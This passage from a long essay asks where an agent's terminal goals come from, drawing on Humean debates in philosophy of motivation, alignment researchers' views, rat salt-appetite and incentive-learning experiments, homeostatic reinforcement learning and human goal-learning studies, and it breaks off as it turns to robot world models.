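Later, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, Hume complains that writers on morals move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining how the second could follow from the first. This passage is the source of Hume's law, although philosophers disagree about how to read it (Millgram, 1997, *Hume on Practical Reasoning*).

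Hume's law is about whether an "ought" can be inferred from facts alone, and his claim about motivation is about what can make a person act. Either could be true without the other. Someone might prove from facts alone that she ought to give blood, yet feel no inclination to do it. Or a robot might be programmed to want soup whenever it believes that it is Tuesday, without inferring that it ought to do anything. Byrnes appeals to Hume's law, but his view of where goals come from depends more on the claim about motivation.

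### Smith's argument from direction of fit

*The Humean Theory of Motivation* (Smith, 1987) is the best-known modern defence of that claim. It uses the idea of *direction of fit*, which philosophers usually trace to Elizabeth Anscombe. In her example, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If either list doesn't match the basket, the detective should correct his list, but the shopper should change what is in the basket.

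Beliefs are like the detective's list and desires are like the shopper's. Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge tends to lose that belief when she looks and sees none, but if she wants there to be milk, she tends to keep wanting it and is disposed to buy some. Smith argues that having a motivating reason involves having a goal, and that having a goal means being in a state that the world has to fit. Such a state is a desire, so every motivating reason involves one. By this test, the fixed prior preferences of active inference are desires.

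Hopes and wishes have the same direction of fit as desires, so Smith widens the term "desire" to "pro-attitude". According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the theory becomes true by definition if anything that gets a person to act counts as a desire. Smith also rejects the idea of a single state with both directions of fit. If one state were both the belief that there is food in the fridge and the desire that there be food in it, seeing an empty fridge would have to both destroy that state and leave it in place. This argument works when the belief and the desire are about the same thing, but it doesn't rule out a single state that is both a belief that lying is cruel and a desire not to lie.

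Philip Pettit replied in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987) that Smith's paper neither identified the central issue nor settled it. Many of Hume's opponents agree that every action involves a desire, and dispute only where the desire comes from. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended* (2009), Sinhababu defends both the claim that action requires desire and the claim that reasoning can change a desire only if another desire is among its premises. Smith's theory lacks the second claim, so it leaves open whether reasoning alone could produce the desire behind an action.

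### Nagel's motivated desires

Thomas Nagel thinks that reasoning alone can supply a goal. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), he distinguishes unmotivated desires, such as hunger, which simply come over us, from motivated desires, which we arrive at by deciding or deliberating. Suppose a man who isn't thirsty packs water for tomorrow's walk. In Nagel's view, he packs it because he sees that he will be thirsty and that his future thirst gives him a reason to act now. He also wants to have water tomorrow, but that desire comes from the same recognition and doesn't explain the packing.

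Nagel argues that a man who foresees a future need and doesn't care about it is failing to treat the present as just one time among others in his life. Nagel extends the argument to other people, claiming that someone who understands that he is one person among many, all equally real, has a reason to relieve another's pain whether or not he feels sympathy.

Nagel shows that finding a desire behind an action doesn't prove Hume right, because the desire might result from the reasoning. But he also describes our acceptance of rational principles as embodied in certain desires, and Adrian Piper objects in *Nagel's Internalism* that this concedes too much to Hume's side. Applying the argument to a planner raises another difficulty. A planner whose scoring counted only today's water could predict tomorrow's thirst perfectly and still pack no water. Nagel would call it irrational, but a better world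 model wouldn't make it pack any.

Stephen Darwall gives a more lifelike example. Roberta grows up comfortably, with only a vague idea that people elsewhere are suffering. At university she sees a film about textile workers with lung disease and low wages, is shocked, and starts giving out leaflets for a boycott. Darwall says her new awareness of the workers' suffering moves her, without any earlier desire to relieve suffering.

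Sinhababu treats Roberta's shock at the film as evidence that she already had an aversion to people suffering. It hadn't affected her before because nothing had brought it to mind, just as his own strong desire for his mother's safety rarely occupies him while she is safe. He imagines another viewer, Pinkerton, who understands the film equally well but dislikes workers and leaves hoping to be hired to break their union. Hunger and thirst already show that desires motivate people, so he thinks it is simpler to explain Roberta's response by a desire than to add a new source of motivation.

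Pinkerton makes it hard to believe that understanding alone moved Roberta, but her shock doesn't prove that she had an earlier desire. On Byrnes's account, vivid suffering could trigger an innate reaction and so lead her to value the workers' welfare for the first time. Her goal would then come from neither reasoning nor an earlier desire.

### Korsgaard on what reason requires

Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about practical reason*, distinguishes *content scepticism*, doubt that reason can guide which ends we pursue, from *motivational scepticism*, doubt that reason could move us even if it did. She argues that motivational scepticism, including Hume's, always depends on content scepticism.

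Korsgaard grants that a reason for action must be capable of motivating people, but only insofar as they are rational. Rage, grief or illness can stop a reason from having its effect, even when the reasoning is only about means. A man may want to keep his teeth, know that he needs a dentist, be able to afford one, and still not go. Hume would have to say that he doesn't really want to keep his teeth, or that he wants something else more, but Korsgaard thinks he may simply be irrational.

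If someone is unmoved by a supposed principle of reason, that doesn't show the principle is false. A sceptic would have to examine the principle itself to show that, and this is called content scepticism. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that a reason must connect with something already in a person's motivations. Korsgaard replies that those motivations could include a capacity to be moved by rational principles. We don't ask what extra desire makes a rational person believe the conclusion of a sound argument, and she sees no more need to ask what makes a rational person act on a sound reason.

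Russell, in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, accepts much of this but objects that Korsgaard explains why reason sometimes fails to move people without explaining how it ever succeeds. Similarly, dampness may explain why a log didn't catch fire, but it doesn't explain how a flame burns a dry one. Hume's followers do explain how reason moves people, since they say that reasons draw their force from existing desires. Russell also thinks Korsgaard's comparison with belief fails at the point her argument depends on, because coming to believe something doesn't set a body in motion.

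Russell's question has an easy answer for a machine. A programmer could add a rule that copies any conclusion of the form "I ought to do X" into the planner's list of goals. The rule would explain how reasoning leads the machine to act, and it wouldn't mention any particular outcome. Hume's followers would say that the rule is itself an evaluator. Korsgaard could answer that a planner also needs built-in rules for drawing conclusions from evidence, which nobody calls desires.

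I think Korsgaard's answer is fair, but a planner without the "ought" rule could still predict everything correctly, whereas one with bad rules of evidence will make bad predictions. To show that a planner without the "ought" rule is reasoning badly, she would need to show that reason requires particular ends, which she doesn't try to do in her argument about motivation.

### Lewis on desire as belief

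In Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989), *Dispositional Theories of Value*, Smith sets out three plausible propositions that seem to conflict: moral judgements express beliefs, they are necessarily connected with motivation, and motivation requires desire. One way to resolve the conflict is to say that some beliefs are desires, so that to want something just is to believe it good. In *Desire as Belief* (1988), David Lewis had argued against a precise version of this view, in which how much a person desires *A* always equals how strongly she believes that *A* is good.

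Suppose Nora may be posted to Lisbon, and she considers four possibilities equally likely. A well-informed colleague then tells her that head office never spares anyone a bad posting. This rules out one possibility, and she divides its probability equally among the other three.

| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| She goes, and going is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She goes, and going is bad | 1/4 | 1/3 |
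| She stays, and going would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She stays, and going would have been bad | 1/4 | 0 |
| **Belief that going is good** | **1/2** | **2/3** |

If desire equals belief in goodness, Nora should now want to go more than before. But the colleague has ruled out only one possibility, in which she stays. In the decision theory Lewis used, the desirability of going is an expected score averaged only over the possibilities in which she goes. Among these, the chance that going is good was 1/2 both before and after the news, so the desirability can't have changed. Lewis proved that such conflicts arise for any agent whose beliefs aren't trivially simple.

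Huw Price replied in 1989 that the anti-Humean should instead match desire to the belief that going is good *supposing that Nora goes*. That belief stays at 1/2 throughout, so the conflict disappears. But this repair makes *U* rigid. If a full description of a possibility settles whether it is good, then supposing that possibility leaves no uncertainty about its goodness, and no evidence can alter how much Nora values it. Evidence would change only how likely she thinks each possibility is. We would still need to know where she got her standard of goodness.

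Lewis's result also leaves Nagel's weaker claim alone. Recognising a reason could cause a desire without the strength of the two always being equal.

### Desires as rewards and feelings as representations

Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) defines desire by its role in learning. Desires move people to act, affect what pleases them, and determine what counts as a reward for them. Schroeder thinks the last role is what makes something a desire and the other two are typical effects. To desire something intrinsically is to represent it as a reward, meaning that the brain's representation of it helps produce the signal that drives reward-based learning. On this theory, a father wants his daughter to be safe if representing her as safe contributes to that signal. The theory also covers wishes nobody can act on, such as wanting a grandfather to have died peacefully.

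In shard theory, rewards produce values, whereas Schroeder holds that an outcome is rewarding because the person desires it. Reasoning could therefore supply a terminal goal only by changing what the reward system responds to. Millidge suggests something similar, that the cortex can train the reward system to respond to abstract ideas.

Critics object that learning isn't essential to desire. An animal might be born with every skill it needs, search for food and enjoy finding it, yet be unable to learn anything from reward. Most people would say it wants food, but Schroeder has to say it doesn't. His theory also depends on correctly identifying the brain's learning signal, and neuroscientists still dispute what dopamine does.

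*On Valence* (Carruthers, 2023) argues that a good or bad feeling represents how good or bad something is for the organism, in evolutionary terms, whereas some philosophers treat the feeling as a command ("more of this!" or "less of this!"). If Carruthers is right, Hume was wrong that passions represent nothing, and the pleasure of eating a sixth doughnut could be an error. Beliefs can also change these feelings. For example, wine tastes better to people who expect it to taste good. But someone who learned that her pleasure misrepresented what would help her survive and reproduce might not care about surviving or reproducing. Reasoning can show her that a feeling is inaccurate without making her want what an accurate one would favour.

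### Reward as evidence about values

The AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell give reasoning a larger role. People often say they thought they wanted something and then found they didn't, and Wentworth and Lorell take this literally. They propose that people have beliefs about their own values as well as about the world, and that reward is evidence about those values.

In one example, a diner enjoys escamoles and concludes that they are good. She hears that they are ant larvae, feels disgusted and lowers her estimate, then raises it again when someone tells her that they are healthy. Finally, she reflects that she would feel disgust at any insect, whatever her values, so her disgust is little evidence about those values.

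This last step is ordinary Bayesian reasoning. Suppose a new dish has a 0.2 chance of going against her values and, independently, a 0.2 chance of triggering an inborn aversion unrelated to them. Either would disgust her, and nothing else would. If she feels disgust, the chance that the dish goes against her values rises to 0.2/0.36, or about 0.56. If she then learns that the dish triggers the aversion, the chance falls back to 0.2. She can discount heroin in the same way, as something that produces reward without serving what she values.

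Byrnes objected that learning about something implies a fact to be learned, and he doubts that people's desires converge on such a fact. He also asked how the brain would identify which part of its world model represents values and connect that part to decisions. Wentworth and Lorell's side guessed that this part has some hardwired structure. They also conceded that people sometimes knowingly act against their values, so estimated values can't directly drive every decision.

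The proposal mostly describes how people discover their goals. If reward is evidence of values that already exist, something else must have produced those values. If no such values exist and a person has only the estimate, its content comes from the rewards and the structure that interprets them. The designer supplies that structure in Dewey's value learner, while in people it would presumably be at least partly innate.

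Wentworth and Lorell give the planner more control. A diner who decides that her disgust is irrelevant changes how she scores the dish without first receiving a new reward.

### Orthogonality

In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the *orthogonality thesis*, which says that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. A machine far more intelligent than any person might have making paperclips as its only final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Korsgaard could therefore accept the thesis and add that the paperclip maker is intelligent but not fully rational.

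One serious objection is that goals and intelligence are not fully independent, because a mind states its goals in concepts that it may later outgrow. Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, calls the relation between them *oblique*. For example, a man whose only aim is to serve a god might become convinced that no god exists. He might then serve his fellow worshippers instead, follow the old commandments for their own sake, or give up. Likewise, a better world model may replace the outcomes that a planner's *U* was defined on, in which case becoming more intelligent would force the planner's goal to change.

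This is a good objection to the idea that a designer can give a learner any goal and expect the goal to stay the same as the learner improves. It is a weaker objection to Bostrom's thesis, which concerns what is possible. The man's discovery forces him to revise his aim but doesn't supply a new one, and a very intelligent machine with an adequate concept of a paperclip could still have the goal of making paperclips.

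The thesis also doesn't imply that reasoning can't produce a goal. Some minds might reason their way to new terminal goals while others of equal intelligence never do, like two planners that differ only in whether they have the "ought" rule. Even if reasoning never produces a goal, some combinations of goal and intelligence might be impossible. For example, an insect can't have the goal of proving a theorem.

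To show that a separate innate evaluator supplies every terminal goal, Byrnes has to show that reasoning can't produce terminal goals, at least in human brains. The orthogonality thesis isn't enough, because it allows for people who acquire some of their goals by reasoning. Sinhababu argues that reasoning can't produce terminal goals in humans, but he thinks it could in other kinds of agent. Even if he is right about humans, it wouldn't follow that the evaluator is separate, since evolution could have built some preferences into the world model.

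## What experiments on animals and people show about how outcomes get their value

Someone who has always had enough salt can imagine what seawater tastes like but may not be able to predict how much she would want it if her body ran short of sodium. Experimenters can put an animal in this position by giving it a bodily need it has never had. Rats have sometimes gone straight for whatever would meet the new need, so something in their brains must already have linked it to that need. At other times they have had to try the outcome first, which means they were learning what to want.

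### Rats that had to taste it first

The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats in a cage with a lever and a chain. Pressing the lever gave the rats sugar water, and pulling the chain gave them food pellets. The researchers then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and put them back in the cage. The lever and chain no longer did anything, so the rats could rely only on their memories. Sugar water relieves thirst better than pellets do, but the rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain.

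Other rats had extra sessions before training, in which they were given free pellets and sugar water from time to time. Rats that had these sessions while thirsty later pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain, but those that had them while hungry showed no preference for the lever. All of them had learned under the same conditions what the lever and chain did, so their predictions should have been equally good. The difference was whether they had ever drunk sugar water when thirsty. Dickinson and Balleine call learning an outcome's value in this way *incentive learning*.

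Balleine found the same with hunger in 1992. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry kept pressing it often when full, and rats that had learned while full pressed it slowly when hungry. They adjusted their pressing only after eating the food in the new state. *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) describes an older case from 1952. Rats that had always been thirsty in a maze knew where both the water and the food were. The first time they were hungry there, they kept running to the water and switched to the food only after eating it while hungry.

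In the notation used earlier, these rats had *P* but lacked the right *U*. This is good evidence against the idea that an animal's planner can look up the innate value of any outcome it can predict. The result fits better with the accounts of Byrnes, Pope and Turner, who all think a plan becomes attractive mainly through experience of reward.

It is hard to rule out that a rat has already had the relevant experience, though. In 1996, another team repeated the sugar-water experiment with a weaker solution and found that thirsty rats favoured the lever at once. Dickinson and Balleine tried the weaker solution and got the same result. They suggested that it tasted much like plain water, which every laboratory rat has drunk when thirsty, so the rats had done their incentive learning long before the experiment began.

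### The salt experiment

Robinson and Berridge (2013) found the opposite in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. They chose salt because laboratory rats get plenty of it in their food and almost never run short.

Twelve rats learned about three metal levers that slid out of the wall, each with its own sound. After one lever appeared, a tube squirted a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. After another, the tube delivered sugar water. The third predicted nothing. Pressing a lever had no effect, so the rats couldn't cause or avoid the squirts.

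After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of severe sodium loss. The next day they presented the levers again, with no squirts.

| Lever | Behaviour during training | First appearance after the injections |
|---|---|---|
| Salt | Turned away, sometimes pressed against the far wall | Approached, sniffed, grasped and nibbled it |
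| Sugar | Approached and nibbled it | No significant change |
| Control | Mostly ignored it | No significant change |

The rats went to the salt lever within seconds, although salt that strong had disgusted them every time they had tasted it. They pressed the lever more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Before any salt arrived, more than 80% of them also made the mouth and paw movements rats make when they taste something pleasant.

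When the squirts resumed later that day, the rats mostly seemed to like them. Overnight they drank about 21 ml of a weaker salt solution, compared with less than 3 ml normally. A few days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the rats had lost most of their interest in the lever, although they hadn't tasted the 9% solution since the day of the test.

Gnawing the lever had never produced salt, so the rats weren't carrying out a sensible plan. In the wild, though, approaching a sign of salt is usually a good idea. Robinson and Berridge mention Kenyan elephants that follow the smell of volcanic smoke back to a cave where they have chewed salty rock. The experiment shows that a predicted outcome suddenly changed in value, but not that the rats could work out how to get it.

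The rats might also have learned about salt from ordinary life, as happened with the weak sugar water. Their food contained a little salt, and they may sometimes have been slightly short of it. Byrnes takes this possibility seriously but thinks an innate link is more likely. The rats would have had to generalise from faintly salty food to a taste that had disgusted them at least 50 times.

### Why remembering past rewards isn't enough

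Suppose a planner like PlaNet had been trained as the rats were, with a reward of −4 for each squirt of salt. Its reward model would take in the predicted taste and the state of the body. It would have many examples of strong salt when the body's sodium was normal, all scored −4, and none when sodium was low. Those examples would give it no reason to predict +4 rather than −4 for the new combination. It would probably predict −4, though a more cautious planner might lower its confidence and explore. The rats instead behaved as if they knew the lever was now good.

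Learning more about the world wouldn't have helped. The planner could already predict the taste perfectly, and even an exact forecast of its sodium level wouldn't show whether low sodium makes salt better or worse.

Byrnes drew this conclusion in an early essay, *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, which he has since replaced with a revised account. He argued that the result rules out any learner that learns about its reward function only from past rewards, which includes MuZero. A planner that could score imagined outcomes with the true reward function would pass the test. AlphaZero can do this because it uses the rules to score the end of a game it has never played. Byrnes doubts that a brain can, because its actual reward depends on thousands of pain receptors, on hormones, and on complicated calculations in several brain regions. It seems unrealistic for the cortex to do all of that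 for a hypothetical meal.

Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula from Zhang, Berridge and colleagues' *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009). In simplified form, it is

$$\tilde V = r + \ln \kappa + \gamma V'$$

Here *r* is the learned value of the cue, κ represents the current state of the brain and body, and γ*V*′ is the discounted value of what comes next, which we can set to zero. In the rats' normal state κ is 1, so its logarithm is 0 and a cue with a learned value of −4 stays at −4. If a need for salt raises κ to about 400, its logarithm is about 6 and the cue's value rises to about 2. Adding the logarithm can make the cue attractive, whereas multiplying −4 by a positive number would leave it negative.

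But if κ were a single number for the whole brain, the same shortage would add 6 to the sugar lever and 6 to the control lever, and the rats would have rushed to all three. So κ must apply selectively to cues for salt, and something must identify those cues. Dayan and Berridge, one of whom helped devise the formula, accept that it describes the change but doesn't explain how the brain computes it.

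### Dayan and Berridge on what a cue predicts

Dayan and Berridge conclude that the rats had stored what the lever predicted, an intensely salty taste, separately from how much they disliked it. When the lever appeared, the brain could retrieve the taste and evaluate it again based on the body's current state. A learner that had stored only a value would have retrieved "bad" and stayed away from the lever.

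They classify this as model-based learning, though of an unfamiliar kind. Psychologists distinguish *instrumental* learning, in which an animal learns what its actions lead to, from *Pavlovian* learning, in which it learns that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs did with food. Theorists had mostly treated Pavlovian learning as model-free, but the salt experiment suggests that it can include a prediction of a specific outcome.

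This prediction could be very simple. Pavlov proposed that a cue comes to activate some of the brain areas that respond to the outcome. The lever would then partly reproduce the taste of salt, and whatever makes real salt attractive to a salt-depleted rat could act on that reproduction. The rat wouldn't need to search through possible futures. Dayan and Berridge stress that the rat doesn't mistake the lever for salt. In another experiment, rats learned to expect food when a second rat appeared, and they groomed the visitor rather than trying to eat it.

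They also cite a 1982 study in which rats whose cortex had been removed could still revalue what they had learned about salt when they became short of it. So the cortex isn't necessary for this change of value, which fits the claim that an evaluator lies outside the main learned planner. The result doesn't show that the evaluation happens in the hypothalamus or brainstem, because the rats still had other regions that Byrnes assigns to the Learning Subsystem, such as the striatum and amygdala.

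Dayan and Berridge consider two explanations for why those rats had to taste the food first. In one, the instrumental system stores how good each outcome was when the animal experienced it, so it has no value for sugar water during thirst until the animal drinks some while thirsty. In the other, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues proposed in 2005, the instrumental planner has access to the new value, but its estimate is uncertain because the state is new. A model-free habit doesn't take the change into account, so its uncertainty stays low. If the system with the lower uncertainty controls behaviour, the habit stays in control until tasting the food removes the planner's uncertainty. Pavlovian predictions may be less uncertain because they don't involve working out what an action will cause.

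Blocking dopamine receptors reduces the attraction of Pavlovian cues but doesn't prevent incentive learning about lever-pressing, which gives some support to treating the two kinds of learning separately. Dayan and Berridge still regard the question as open, and say nobody has yet proposed a full algorithm for the Pavlovian case.

### Byrnes on how close the outcome is

Byrnes explains the salt result as an override. The scorecard predicts a salty taste whether or not the rat needs salt, but hardwired circuits give that prediction a negative value when the rat has enough salt and a positive value when it is short of salt. The rat has to learn that the lever predicts salt, but the rule for when salt is good comes from evolution.

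A similar innate rule must exist for thirst, so Byrnes has to explain why it didn't help the rats at the lever. He argues that most scorecard entries fade quickly when an outcome is further off. In the salt experiment, the squirt came at the moment the lever withdrew, after eight seconds. In the sugar-water experiment, the rat had to press the lever, walk to a dispenser, push open a flap and drink. By Byrnes's account, the thought of pressing the lever activated the learned valence prediction, which reaches further ahead, but hardly activated the entry for drinking. The Steering Subsystem therefore couldn't apply its rule about thirst to the Learning Subsystem's forecast of a drink.

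The best evidence for this comes from Balleine's 1992 experiment, in which rats pressed a lever and then opened a flap to reach food. Rats that had learned while hungry and were now full pressed the lever often but seldom opened the flap. Rats that had learned while full and were now hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often. The same animals, with the same experience of the food, adjusted their flap opening to their current hunger but not their lever pressing. The smell of the food could have explained this, but a 1995 follow-up found that incentive learning mattered slightly for actions just before the outcome and more for earlier ones.

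Dickinson tells a story about himself that fits this pattern. On holiday in Sicily he ate watermelon, then drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He began to feel nauseous only when he got near the stalls, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. His plan had relied on the old value of watermelon, although part of his brain had already changed its response to the fruit.

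The story is also a problem for Byrnes's account. After gagging, Dickinson would presumably have felt nauseated just thinking about watermelon, which suggests that some bodily predictions do extend to remote possibilities, at least in people. Byrnes conceded in January 2026 that he had oversimplified this point.

The effects of distance from the outcome and type of learning are hard to separate, because Pavlovian cues usually come just before the outcome and instrumental actions often come earlier. The flap supports Byrnes's account if opening it counts as an instrumental action. Dayan and Berridge could say that the food dispenser is itself a Pavlovian cue, which rats approach because food appears there. They too report that cues and actions further from the outcome are more resistant to revaluation. Repeating the salt experiment with a half-minute gap between the lever and the squirt could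 test the two accounts. If the rats still learned what the lever predicted but no longer rushed to it when short of salt, the result would support Byrnes's explanation.

An experiment that Dickinson and a colleague published in 1983 shows how easily a result of this kind can mislead. In simplified form, the cage had salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For some rats, pressing a lever opened the salt-water door while the plain-water door opened by itself, and for the others it was the reverse. When the rats became short of salt, both groups pressed the lever more, and they pressed it equally often. Seen alone, the increase in the first group could be mistaken for a plan to get salt. The need for salt seems to have made the rats more active in a place they associated with salt, without raising the value of the action that produced it.

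Together the two lines of research support a limited version of the innate-evaluator view. For salt, the value of an outcome in a new bodily state seems to come from an inherited rule. But that rule affects the value of what is about to happen much more than it affects a plan several steps long, and a planner that looks further ahead has to rely on values it has learned. A rat that presses a lever for sugar water when thirsty had to drink some first to learn its value, but it still owes its preference to the innate circuits that made that first drink satisfying.

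An active-inference agent could also pass the salt test if its prior preferences assigned a high probability to a salty taste whenever it was low on sodium. It would need that preference before it had ever been low on sodium, so it couldn't have learned the preference from its own experience.

### Reward as a shrinking deficit

In 2014, Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin gave the link between need and reward a mathematical form, now called *homeostatic reinforcement learning*. Like Juechems and Summerfield's later theory, it treats reward as progress towards a set point. Their measure of need, or *drive*, is

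$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^{*} - h_i|^{\,n}\Big)^{1/m}, \qquad r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

where *h<sub>i</sub>* is the present level of something the body regulates, such as sodium or temperature, and *h<sub>i</sub>*\* is its set point. If *n* is larger than *m*, a big deficit counts for more than its size alone would suggest.

For example, if sodium is the only variable, with a set point of 10, *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, then drive is the square of the sodium level's distance from that set point. The table shows the reward for a mouthful that adds 4 units.

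| Sodium before | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 16 | −16 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 36 | 4 | 32 |
| 2 | 64 | 16 | 48 |

The same mouthful is harmful to an animal at its set point, makes no difference to a slightly depleted one, and is very rewarding to a badly depleted one. This explains how an animal can find salt disgusting one week and delicious the next without having a separate like and dislike for it.

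The formula alone doesn't explain how a rat could know this in advance. A learner that only stored its rewards would have recorded −16 for the salt lever and would avoid it when depleted. To predict 32, it would have to expect a mouthful of salt, estimate how much sodium it contains before any reaches the blood, and apply the drive formula. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applies the theory to salt and treats taste as a brief signal that the brain combines with a slower signal of need. Disrupting either signal impairs an animal's appetite for salt.

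*Reward Bases* (2024) proposes a simpler explanation of the salt result. In this model, the brain learns a separate value for each type of reward and weights these values by the state of the body. Suppose the salt lever predicts 4 units of salt and no sugar. With a weight of −1 on salt, the lever is worth −4. When the body runs short of salt, the weight changes to +1 and the lever is immediately worth 4, while the sugar lever's value doesn't change. Standard reinforcement learning can't make this immediate adjustment because it stores only one total value for each cue.

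This weakens Dayan and Berridge's argument that instant revaluation is a sign of a world model. A learner could pass the test by storing several totals, without being able to imagine anything. It would still need the right weight for salt in a state it had never been in. It couldn't learn that weight from experience, except by generalising from milder shortages, so an inherited rule is the natural candidate. The resulting design, in which an innate rule combines learned predictions, looks a lot like Byrnes's scorecard.

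The brain's reward signals can change quickly when a rat no longer wants a food. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum important for motivation, while rats saw cues for food. Once the rats had eaten their fill, the cues immediately triggered less dopamine release, even before the rats had experienced the cue and the unwanted food together again.

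Robinson and Berridge had found related changes in 21 other rats by staining their brains for Fos, a protein that neurons make after being active. In part of the nucleus accumbens, Fos was up by about 1,700% in depleted rats that saw the salt lever. Depletion without the lever had a smaller effect in fewer places. Each group contained only a handful of rats, and the reported increase in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region often linked with value, was not statistically significant.

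It is still unclear whether dopamine causes the attraction to salt. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) found that dopamine neurons' response to the taste of salt depended on the animal's need for it. But blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not change the animals' appetite for salt, though it did change how much water they drank. A brain signal that tracks an animal's needs therefore may not cause the animal to act on them.

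### When an instruction makes an image rewarding

No inherited rule could specify that a particular meaningless pattern is worth getting, yet people adopt such goals all the time, for instance when they play a new card game. McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2021), in *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, tested whether such a goal can take the place of a reward in learning.

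In one experiment, participants learned by trial and error which choices led to success. In one condition, success earned a familiar reward. In the other, success was an unfamiliar image that counted only because participants had been told to treat it as their goal. The goals were temporary, so participants couldn't build up a history of good experiences with any of them. They had to remember their current goal and compare each outcome with it.

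Participants learned from the images much as they learned from familiar rewards. Brain scans showed reliable reward-like responses in dopamine circuits to images that signalled success. McDougle and colleagues also found evidence that prefrontal areas involved in *executive function*, the ability to hold information in mind and use it to control behaviour, may help shape these responses.

An earlier version of the study, *Executive modulation of brain reward systems endows goals with value*, reports that people who did better on a separate test of executive function also learned better from goals, and that this relationship was specific to goals. Anne Collins, one of the researchers, had proposed that working memory helps to define the reward function for outcomes that have no established value. The correlation fits her proposal, but it could also mean that people with poor memories sometimes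 forgot which image they were looking for, even though they might have been just as pleased as anyone else when they recognised it. Giving people numbers to remember during the task would show whether memory load interferes with learning from goals. Researchers would also need to check that people still knew which image they were looking for, to tell whether they had forgotten the goal or found reaching it less rewarding.

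Instructions can also reverse the usual relation between value and choice. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, point out that earlier experiments nearly always asked people to choose the best option, so the most rewarding option was also the one that best fitted the instruction. In three behavioural studies and one brain-imaging study, they sometimes asked for the worst option instead, so that someone who loves peaches and hates liver should pick the liver. Both choices and brain activity depended mainly on how well an option matched the instruction. They could still detect separate signals of how rewarding each option would be, so the instruction hadn't simply replaced people's ordinary likes and dislikes.

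Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that many signals researchers have identified as value could reflect attention, planned movements or the vigour of a response, since these all tend to vary with value. The brain's response to a goal image might reflect attention, because the participant is looking for the image. But attention alone wouldn't explain why participants repeated the choices that had produced it, so the image was acting at least partly as a reward.

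This supports Millidge's suggestion that the cortex can train the reward system to respond to abstract ideas. It also shows that what counts as a reward can change within seconds. The incentive-learning rats had to drink sugar water while thirsty before they would work for it, but a person needs only a sentence to start working for an image.

The result is awkward for Schroeder's theory of desire, in which wanting something for its own sake means representing it as a reward. If the image helps produce the brain's reward signal, his theory seems to imply that participants wanted a meaningless pattern for its own sake until the next instruction arrived. He could answer that they represented success as the reward and the image only as a sign of success.

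### How an innate-evaluator theorist can reply

Someone who thinks all terminal goals come from innate drives can give much the same answer as Schroeder. The participants had agreed to take part and presumably wanted to do the task well. They may also have wanted the experimenter to think well of them, or just to finish without feeling foolish. Since childhood, thoughts such as "I got it right" have come with praise and relief. On Byrnes's account, this would have given such thoughts a high valence. The instruction then only had to change the participants' beliefs about which image meant they had got it right.

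The image probably isn't a terminal goal, because it would lose its value as soon as the experimenter named a different image as the goal. The wish to succeed lasts from one instruction to the next, but the study doesn't explain where that wish comes from.

*Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) gives a reason why such an image might still act so much like a terminal goal while the task lasts. It distinguishes selecting a goal from pursuing it. People weigh advantages and disadvantages carefully before they commit to a goal, but afterwards, progress towards it largely determines what they value. Someone doing a jigsaw can be delighted to find a piece of sky without thinking about why she started the puzzle. If this is right, what people find rewarding while they pursue a goal is little evidence of where the goal came from, which depends on why they chose it.

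This reply seems right about where the participants' goal came from, but it requires a partial concession about where the scoring happens. No circuit in the brainstem can recognise the image, and no earlier reward had trained a predictor to respond to it, so the participant's brain had to judge the outcome against her own memory of the instruction. For a short time, then, part of the evaluator was inside the planner, and the planner could change that part by attending to a new instruction.

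The reply is also too easy to give, because almost anything a person does in a laboratory could come from wanting approval or wanting to feel competent. The innate-evaluator view therefore risks explaining any result. It would be more convincing if it predicted differences between people. For example, people who care little about approval or doing well should show weaker reward responses to the goal image than others with equally good memories, and should learn from it more slowly. If their responses were just as strong, the theorist would have to find another drive behind them or accept that holding a goal in mind can be enough to make reaching it rewarding.

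## What artificial planners with learned world models show

An experimenter can get a person to work for a meaningless image by saying one sentence, but can only indirectly study what the sentence changed in the person's brain. Researchers have much better access to artificial planners. They can train a world model before choosing a goal, give the same model different goals, or edit a network while it plays a game.

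### Robots that take their goal from a photograph

Assran and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a robot's world model without rewards. The design follows part of an architecture that the AI researcher Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. The researchers first trained an *encoder*, a network that turns an image into a grid of numbers called features, by having it predict missing parts of a large amount of video. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on about 62 hours of video of a robot arm and a record of the arm's movements. The predictor learned to forecast the next frame's features from what had happened so far and the arm's next movement. The data had no labels for what the arm's operators were trying to do or whether they succeeded.

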